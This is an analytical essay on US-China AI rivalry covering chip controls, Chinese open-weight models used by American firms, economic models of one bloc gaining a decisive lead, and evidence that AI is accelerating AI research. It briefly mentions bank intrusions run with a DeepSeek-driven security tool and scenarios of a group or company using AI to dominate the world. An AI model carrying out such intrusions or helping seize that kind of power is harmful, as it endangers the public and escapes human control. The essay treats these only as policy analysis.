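People also take secrets with them, in memory and on laptops. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded an AI company in Shanghai, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. A judge later threw out the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months, and the Justice Department is appealing. AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the State Department then imposed sanctions on Ding's company, a start-up programme that had invested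 in it, and three related entities.

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent access to one in a data centre abroad, and a rule that covers only shipments does not prevent this.

Attacks cross the boundary between the American and Chinese spheres most easily of all. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, run by a DeepSeek model. The use of Chinese software does not show that China was involved. Anyone can download such a tool and use it against a bank on any continent, so neither the American nor the Chinese government controls how far these attacks reach.

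All this helps explain why Chinese models are only months behind even though Chinese data centres are so much smaller. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that one could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.

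Five months is only slightly less than six, and this comparison covers one skill. It also counts from when Anthropic announced its model, which must have existed for some time before. But the result is still surprising if one expects capability to follow computing power closely. Diffusion explains part of it. The rest may be that training one strong model takes only some of a country's chips, so a shortage would show up more in how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve.

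### Chinese models on American servers

The chairmen opened their investigation in April 2026. They were worried by a remark from Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). They also looked at the delivery company DoorDash and at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The chairmen's explanation is that such models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

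Airbnb's version of Qwen runs on servers in the United States and handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

It is therefore unclear whether Airbnb is a client of the Chinese side at all. Tom pays Birch every year, and Birch has to keep turning up to defend him. Alibaba does nothing for Airbnb after the download, so Airbnb is more like someone in Ash's town who has copied a lock design from Birch's. Alibaba cannot raise the price of Airbnb's copy, read the conversations or switch the model off. By contrast, a company that sends its questions to a server in China has a supplier that can do all three.

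The chairmen worry that a company will build its products around Qwen and then find that Alibaba has decided not to publish the next version. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairmen also warn that a model reflects its developers' training and priorities, possibly in ways that ordinary tests would miss. They compare Chinese models to the Huawei network equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

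This comparison is partly persuasive. The chairmen are right that finding every copy of a model is harder than finding a radio on a tower. But an old copy would keep working if relations broke down, so Airbnb would have time to replace it. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and build up American open models, but they would let most companies choose which models to use.

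### A border in some layers

Whether the result looks like territorial division depends on which part of AI one looks at.

| | What keeps the sides apart | What crosses | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American licences, Chinese substitutes | Licensed sales until November 2026, suspected smuggling | Territorial division |
| Data centres | Local law and ownership | Rented capacity abroad | Territorial division |
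| Government and military use | Bans on foreign suppliers | Little, at least openly | Territorial division |
| Remote access to models | Providers' refusals, government rules | Proxy accounts, Chinese services abroad | Partly interspersed |
| Open-weight models | Very little | Almost anything published | Interspersed clients |

American companies can openly run Chinese models such as Qwen, but Chinese developers have less access to American models. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in 2024, and some Chinese developers use fraudulent accounts because they can't buy access. China also requires companies to register chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public.

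Users of different AI models can probably live side by side, unlike clients of different protective agencies in Nozick's account, who cannot do so for long unless the agencies share a court. Two travel companies on the same street can use Qwen and an American model without any conflict between the models. Nozick's agencies enter a declining spiral because protection is worth less to a client when other people's agencies are stronger, so clients leave the weaker ones. A customer-service model is worth about as much to its owner however good the neighbour's is, so no such spiral begins.

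Security is the exception because the value of AI there is relative, as the value of protection was for Nozick. A bank with last year's model may be in trouble if its attacker has this year's. That would explain why both governments have started with defence, critical infrastructure and their own offices, and have left everyday uses such as holiday bookings alone.

The United States and China are forming separate spheres in hardware and state use, but they share a market, with some disputes. Law could still divide that market. If the American order to federal agencies were extended to cover banks and hospitals, or if Beijing stopped its leading companies from publishing their best models, many users would have to pick a side without moving.

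### Third countries

The United States and China also compete in the rest of the world, where neither has a home advantage. Chinese models have gained ground abroad since early 2025 because they are cheap and improving. China's State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and the House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who hope that cheap exports will bind users to Chinese technology. But China has few chips to spare, so it can offer foreign governments models more easily than data centres to run them in, while the United States can offer both at a higher price.

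Some countries use both American and Chinese technology. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the main AI company of the United Arab Emirates, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In hardware, G42 seems to have joined the American bloc. A year later, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on Alibaba's Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Singapore's national programme for South-East Asian language models also adopted Qwen in 2025, after earlier work with Meta's Llama.

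France is the best-known example of a country with its own developer. Mistral, a company in Paris, trains its own models and sells them partly to customers who want to depend on neither superpower. However, it uses Nvidia chips, so it still depends on the United States for hardware. Few countries could do much better, since very few can make advanced chips.

For the next few years, a country that uses American chips and Chinese models probably has more to fear from an American decision than from a Chinese one. The US government can refuse to license next year's chips, and an American court can order an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores abroad. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Europe is therefore something like Davidson's strip of land, except that the owner can enforce its rules there. The Chinese government can stop the release of new models, but people can keep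 using the ones they have already downloaded.

These cases show that mixing is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is. A government may also announce a national AI programme while its citizens and companies keep using whatever AI is cheapest.

### Is it really a two-sided race?

Some researchers think the idea of two blocs racing each other is partly an American narrative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how it took hold. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as the most competent people. Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. Yet Rendall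 and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

It matters who promotes the idea of an AI race between the United States and China, because companies can use it to get lighter regulation or more government support. If officials believe in the race, they will also adopt controls that bring it about. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the critics cited by Rendall and colleagues, titled his essay on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

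China's conduct in 2026 only partly fits the sceptical view. Its companies are trying to build their own versions of Anthropic's Mythos, and its government has blocked the sale of Manus and drafted export controls. China is competing, but most of what it has done is consistent with wanting customers, secure networks and independence from American chips. A country can want these things without trying to be first to superintelligence.

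The pressure on American companies may come mainly from one another. Suppose a leading American company holds back a model for three months of extra testing. When the testing ended, a Chinese rival that had been five months behind would still be two months behind, but an American rival that had been one month behind would have led for two months. American companies also compete for the same engineers, investors and large customers, and a Chinese company has little chance of winning most of these. So a promise by China to slow down might not slow American companies much.

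This is less true at the cheap end of the market, where Qwen won Airbnb's business. It may also be less true inside the American government, because security officials who worry about Chinese cyberattacks do not care much which American company has the best model.

The race story has a more serious defence that does not depend on anyone's present intentions. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI could use it to speed up its own research, pull further ahead, and become able to overpower everyone else. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, in a passage they quote, thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. If the two governments came to believe this point was near, each would have a reason to race,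 even if the story was mostly fiction when Americans started telling it.

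## Could one AI bloc outgrow the other?

The United States and China could not keep dividing AI between them if one became so much stronger that the other no longer mattered. In Boulding's model, the weaker side can lose all its territory even if both sides grow at the same rate. Advanced AI might also make the larger economy grow faster than the smaller one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could gain such a lead through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone, rather than through the military breakthrough people tend to imagine. Its author, Tom Davidson (not the Davidson who criticised Nozick's borders), leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, and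 he describes his conclusions as tentative.

### A lead that widens by itself

National economies now grow roughly exponentially. If one economy is eight times the size of another and both grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one will still be eight times the size in a century.

Tom Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on building more workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. But if it did, an economy's growth rate would rise as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the formula

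Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the strength of the feedback. The economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1, the leader grows by 2 per cent a year at first and the follower by 1 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
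|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The ratio rises from 2 to 6 in 40 years, although neither economy interferes with the other. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can only apply before physical limits slow growth.

Both economies are on the same path, with the follower always 50 years behind, but each year of that lag means a larger difference in output as growth speeds up. In Tom Davidson's more realistic example, the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 per cent. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks.

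### Half of world output

The formula leaves out trade between countries. Suppose the United States and three other economies each have an output of 1. If all four are isolated, they grow at the same rate and the United States keeps its quarter of the total. If the other three trade so freely with each other that they count as one economy with an output of 3, then after 30 years they produce 30 and the United States produces about 1.4, which is less than 5 per cent of the total.

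A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else by going it alone. The United States has about a quarter and China about a fifth. Forethought points out that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 72 per cent of world output. If China's did instead, China would have two thirds. The comparison is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8 per cent of world output.

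A bloc of countries could pass the threshold sooner. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, by the figures Tom Davidson uses, but without Canada's 2 per cent the bloc would fall below half.

Tom Davidson next considers supply chains. No country can make advanced chips alone. The machines that print them come from ASML, a Dutch company, and other steps take place elsewhere. A sudden end to trade might cut output to a third everywhere but leave the leader's share unchanged. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years, and the leader might accept that setback in exchange for lasting dominance. It might not even have to stop trading, since a credible threat to do so could win it better terms. He considers a gradual separation especially plausible.

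This answer depends on the losses being about equal. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output. If its output falls to a third of its earlier level while everyone else's falls only to a half, each side is left with 20 per cent of the original world output, and the leader has lost its majority. A leader that depends on a few foreign suppliers might well be hit harder than the rest of the world combined.

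### Copying the leader

Tom Davidson is least sure about diffusion. The leader has to invent new technology, whereas others can copy it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He says a single graph published when OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, made it much easier for others to build something similar. People can also take apart a chip or a robot they have bought.

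To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales. Suppose an American company sells a German factory access to an AI that designs better robots. Both companies gain, and Germans learn how to make the robots. The American company has no reason to charge for what the rest of Germany learns, so only a government that cares about relative size would block the sale. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI is more valuable when combined with them. So Tom Davidson expects much of the new machinery to be built abroad, even if American AI designs it.

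He can imagine two situations in which a government would try to prevent diffusion. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to control trade. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to prevent diffusion.

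But diffusion might nearly stop by itself once AI systems do the research. Technology spreads partly because people leak secrets, change jobs and sell information to foreign governments. If no human understands the latest designs, people can't pass them on, and leaks may be easier to prevent from AI systems in a guarded data centre than from a whole industry. Copying a product also takes time. If engineers need a year to take apart a machine and build their own version, and the leader makes a century's progress in that year, their copy will be obsolete before they finish it.

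The size of the leader's lead depends on how much AI speeds up copying relative to invention. Suppose the leader makes 10 inventions a year and the follower copies a fifth of what it lacks each year. The gap settles at 50 inventions, because the follower then copies 10 a year too. If AI makes the leader invent a hundred times faster and the follower still copies a fifth of what it lacks each year, the gap settles at 5,000. If copying also becomes a hundred times faster, the gap settles at 50 again.

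A lagging bloc's chance of catching up depends heavily on its own AI. A bloc with good AI can use it to study foreign products, and copying something should be easier than inventing it. But if research ran at a hundred times its present speed, a bloc six months behind would be 50 years behind by today's standards, and it might not understand what it was copying. Diffusion would probably keep the blocs fairly close if progress only doubled or tripled in speed. With much faster progress, a lag of a few months could end the competition.

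### Fifty-one against forty-nine

The last objection is that one group outgrowing the rest would set a precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1 per cent of world output. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and the process could repeat. People who foresaw this might prefer that no group outgrow the rest.

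Looking ahead probably helps less than one might hope. Two equal partners are safe from each other because neither has more than half, but in a group of three, two can outgrow the third. Four are safe if nobody will join a group that would later drop some of its members, because a majority would take three people, and those three would then drop one. The same reasoning gives safe sizes of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so 64 of the 100 people could outgrow the other 36 and then stay together.

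Real blocs have unequal members, which makes the problem worse for America's allies. The United States produces about 49.5 per cent of the output of the bloc described above. After outgrowing China, it would need to join with only one ally, even Australia, to outgrow all the others.

Forethought suggests four reasons a bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that no smaller group within the bloc could use against the rest. They might use AI to make binding promises. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. Tom Davidson finds the ideology and government points most convincing. The government point doesn't apply to an alliance, which has no common government. Its members would be in much the same position as three protective agencies, any two of which could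 combine against the third.

### Making a lead permanent

Growth has to slow eventually, and followers could then catch up. A country might prevent this by using its temporary lead to take unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country with 90 per cent of world output could make its lead permanent by claiming 90 per cent of the solar system. It is less clear that a country with 60 per cent of output could claim more than 60 per cent of the solar system, because other countries would have good reason to resist.

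Tom Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it has the only advanced AI, owns $1 trillion of machinery, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the machinery can double itself every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital everyone else owns. If doubling takes a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers, it ends up with only about $1.7 trillion. He originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but later added that the relevant AI would be far more capable than he had assumed, which makes the scenario more plausible. The company would still need its government not to interfere.

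### Sytsma's model of two blocs

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, studied the same possibility with a more detailed model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that compounds until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

This differs from Bostrom's concept because a richer country can't always dominate others. The American economy is many times larger than North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become political or military dominance.

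The model follows three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, measures how much more its economy uses AI. The hardware gap, h, measures how much more capacity it has to run AI. All three are natural logarithms of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Apart from a temporary head start, the gaps change each year by

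- x: ax + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)
- z: bz + ρx, minus τ(z − h) if z is larger than h
- h: ch + μy

The letters a, b and c are self-feedback terms. If a is negative, the technology gap tends to close because the follower copies and catches up. If a is −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the gap grows faster as it widens. This is usually called an intelligence explosion.

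The other terms connect the gaps to one another. Developers learn from seeing their AI used, so a lead in deployment improves technology at rate β. Better AI attracts more use at rate ρ. Income pays for hardware at rate μ, and y is the income gap. If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds it back with strength τ.

Suppose first that there is plenty of hardware. The gaps then close only if

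a + b < 0 and ab > βρ

The first condition requires that the gaps tend to close on average when left alone. The second compares this tendency with the feedback loop between technology and deployment. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|b|, which can sustain a technology gap of βρ/(ab). The lead shrinks with each pass through the loop if βρ/(ab) is less than 1, and grows if it is more than 1, even though both gaps would close without the loop.

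When hardware is short and investment adjusts quickly, the conditions become

a + c + μ < 0 and a(c + μ) > βμ

The leader now learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run, so its lead has to grow through income and new hardware. Sytsma also requires τ to be larger than b, which always holds when b is negative.

### Three cases, with and without a hardware limit

Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In the three cases below, a, b and c are equal. The last two columns compare the two sides of the second condition, with the gap-closing forces on the left.

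| Case | a, b, c | β | ρ | μ | Plenty of hardware | Hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0625 > 0.005, closes | 0.06 > 0.0005, closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0225 < 0.08, widens | 0.015 > 0.01, closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 < 0.81, widens | 0.02 < 0.09, widens |

In the scaling wall case, AI stops improving much, copying is quick, and the leader learns little from using its AI. The gap halves every three or four years with or without a hardware limit.

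In the development flywheel case, copying is also fairly quick, but each bloc learns a great deal from use. With plenty of hardware, the gap doubles about once a year. Because the gap is a logarithm, successive doublings turn a twofold lead into a fourfold one and then a sixteenfold one. When hardware is limited, the gap still doubles about every four and a half years, because the leader uses its higher income to buy more hardware.

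The hardware limit changes the answer only in the stable gap case. Without the limit, the gap doubles about every five years, despite the name. With it, the leader's use of AI soon outgrows its hardware, and the gap then closes slowly, taking about 32 years to halve. Over Sytsma's 20-year period, the lead looks lasting but bounded.

This result is sensitive to μ. If μ rises from 0.05 to 0.065, the gap widens even with the hardware limit. Sytsma chose the range of μ to represent extra spending on AI hardware of 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP a year. So whether the follower eventually catches up could depend on whether the leader puts 5 or 6.5 per cent of its income into hardware.

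The limit also holds back only the leader, and only when its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. A follower that is short of chips should also fall behind in using AI, but the equations have no term for this. China is currently short of chips, as its data centres show, so the model may understate how much an American lead in chips could widen the other gaps.

### Four thousand simulations

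Nobody knows the real values of most of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and investment speed (quick or slow to adjust). Each run simulates 20 years. The table sorts the runs by whether the gaps tend to close and, if not, whether the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's.

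| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, below hundredfold | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
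| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Overall, the gaps close in about 21 per cent of runs and widen in 79 per cent. A longer head start hardly changes these shares, but it makes a hundredfold gap more common because a larger initial lead needs less growth to reach that size. Slow investment mainly delays the outcome. A gap can widen and still be small. In the middle group, the leader ends up only about 30 per cent richer on average.

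The 79 per cent depends heavily on how often one assumes an intelligence explosion, so it is not an estimate of how likely a decisive economic advantage is. Sytsma drew a, the self-feedback of technology, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the draws were positive. Every positive draw breaks the condition for closing the gap when hardware is plentiful. If all of these runs count as widening, the gaps close in more than half of the remaining 38 per cent.

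Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive a. Those 1,942 were nearly four fifths of all the runs with an intelligence explosion, while the other 82 were about one in twenty of the runs without one. Sytsma attributes 80 of the 82 to the leader's reinvestment of income in hardware and only 2 to the loop between technology and use. That loop usually runs into a hardware shortage before it can produce so large a gap by itself. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others took longer.

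The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from the finding that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. He assumes that automated research would quadruple this rate, that half of the improvement matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the extra speed gives the leader a lasting edge:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

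This calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, but in the model *a* multiplies the existing gap. The two are the same only when the gap is 1, a lead of about 2.7 to 1. With a larger lead, the model makes the leader pull away faster than the calculation supports, which probably exaggerates the results of longer runs.

### What could the follower do?

Sytsma also tested whether either of two policy packages could still prevent a hundredfold gap if the follower adopted it once the leader was five times richer. The first, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder to build new capacity. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40 per cent, and lowers a by 0.04 and c by 0.02. The second, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards and purchasing rules. Its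 medium version cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers b by 0.02.

| Package | Avoided, with intelligence explosion | Average delay | Avoided, without one | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
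| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

"Avoided" means the gap stayed below a hundredfold until year 20, and the delays are for the runs that still reached a hundredfold gap. Denial works well when the lead comes from reinvested income, because it interrupts several steps of the reinvestment loop, but it does little against an intelligence explosion.

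Part of the reason is that Sytsma made the packages small compared with the explosion. The strong version of denial lowers a by 0.06, but a can be as high as 0.50. This turns only about an eighth of the positive draws negative, which is close to the share of hundredfold gaps that strong denial avoids. A policy that lowered a by 0.3 would presumably do much better, though it is hard to say what such a policy would be.

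Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This seems right for intelligence explosions, where strong denial avoids about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it starts early. It seems less right for the other runs, where moving from weak to strong denial triples the success rate even after the leader has become five times richer. Strong denial also works about equally well in these runs over a range of early starting points. But this group contains only about 80 runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

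In the model, the follower applies the packages to the leader, although they look like American policy towards China. If the United States is ahead, China would have to cut off American access to chips, which it has little power to do. China could more easily attempt containment by offering other countries its own cheap models, but containment is the weaker policy in every row of the table.

### What the model leaves out

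Sytsma's main assumption is that AI can replace human workers in every task. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption. He finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but that additional AI adds less to output and the loops are weaker when people still do much of the work.

He also assumes that the strength of each feedback stays constant. But followers may try harder as they fall further behind, and they may have more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would eventually stop widening, though it could still be very large. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income would not be its equal, but might keep enough capacity to run its own territory.

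Other simplifications could bias the result in either direction. Each bloc makes a single good, saves a fixed share of its income, and has one kind of hardware. The model does not explicitly include trade between the blocs, so Tom Davidson's example of a German factory that learns by using American AI is covered only by a general rate of diffusion. The model also assumes that the AI systems do what their owners want, that nobody forms a new alliance, and that the follower does not attack while it still can.

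### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Sytsma's results depend mostly on whether *a* is positive, so it matters whether AI is already helping developers to build better AI. The most direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent months studying this inside Anthropic. In its November 2026 report, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

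Anthropic's formal threshold for this requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Since the range starts at 1.3, the true figure could still be below 2, but some acceleration seems likely.

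The cause is harder to establish. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models began to improve faster by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the best models overall to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

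Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support. It found that progress on three of four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. This suggests that a new training method accounts for at least the earlier acceleration, but it doesn't explain why METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, attributed most of the recent speed-up to AI.

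More evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of how well its models do this and argues that better prediction underlies most other progress in AI. The standard measure of prediction is loss, which falls as predictions improve.

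*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

A backlog of research may explain part of the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the change coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those years. If so, the earlier rate was unusually low and the recent one includes delayed gains, so the factor of seven overstates any lasting change. A few more models should help settle this, since a backlog would raise the rate only temporarily.

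Loss also misses a good deal of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't measure the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so faster progress there would not show up in these figures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

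Even if AI is speeding up research now, the acceleration might not continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about this bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. He thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but far from inevitable.

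An intelligence explosion in Sytsma's sense also requires the leader to gain more than the follower. Chinese developers can use their own AI for research, and they also benefit from anything they copy from American companies. So far they have stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power, which suggests that diffusion has been strong. But this happened mostly while people were still doing the research.

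The gap between American and Chinese AI is usually measured in months. A steady lag in months is weak evidence that the two blocs are keeping pace, because the same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose American AI improves by one unit a month and Chinese AI is five months behind, a gap of five units. If progress doubles in speed on both sides and the lag stays at five months, the gap grows to ten units. China would have to cut its lag to two and a half months to keep the gap at five units.

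## Would rival AI blocs stay at peace while their strength is changing?

A follower that expects to be far weaker in two years has a reason to act this year. Birch was in a mild version of this position when it defied the court because Ash might soon become dominant. Birch could also have attacked Ash while the two were still evenly matched, even if it had no grievance and both managers knew exactly how strong each agency was.

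### Why a declining side might attack

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when war is so wasteful. There is nearly always a way to divide the stakes that both sides would prefer to war. Sometimes they miss it because each has information the other lacks. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even, so their estimated chances of winning added up to more than 100%. But states can also go to war when they agree completely about their chances, because of a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot promise to stay content with today's terms.

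Let p be the declining side's chance of winning a war now and p′ its chance later. Count what is at stake as 1, and let war cost the declining side c₁ and the rising side c₂. The declining side expects p − c₁ from attacking now. If it waits, the rising side will be able to get (1 − p′) − c₂ by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining side at most p′ + c₂. So it attacks if

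p − p′ > c₁ + c₂

Suppose Birch has a 50 per cent chance of beating Ash now, but only a 20 per cent chance once Ash has finished expanding. If each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, attacking now is worth 0.4 to Birch. If Birch waits, Ash will be able to get 0.7 by fighting, so Birch can keep at most 0.3. Birch therefore attacks. If each side would lose 0.2 instead, attacking now is worth only 0.3 to Birch. Waiting leaves it up to 0.4, because Ash would also lose more by fighting, so Birch keeps the peace even though it is declining just as fast.

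The war in the first case is wasteful for both agencies. Like Birch, Ash expects only 0.4 from it, so both would prefer any lasting deal that gave Birch between 0.4 and 0.6. Ash would sign such a deal today, but Birch knows that Ash would ask for new terms once it could get 0.7 by fighting.

The condition assumes that both sides care mostly about the long run, so Ash cannot secure peace with one large payment before it grows. It also assumes that Birch will later get the best terms it could hope for. If Ash offered worse terms, Birch would attack in more cases.

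Powell (2006) showed that several explanations of wars, coups and civil conflicts share this structure. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would together lose by fighting. The speed of a decline therefore matters as well as its size. If Birch's chances fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in ten yearly steps of 0.03, no step would exceed the combined loss of 0.2. Birch would wait each year because it could fight the next year on almost the same terms, and it could lose most of its influence without a war. Rapid AI progress might cause the whole drop of 0.3 in one year, which would exceed the combined loss.

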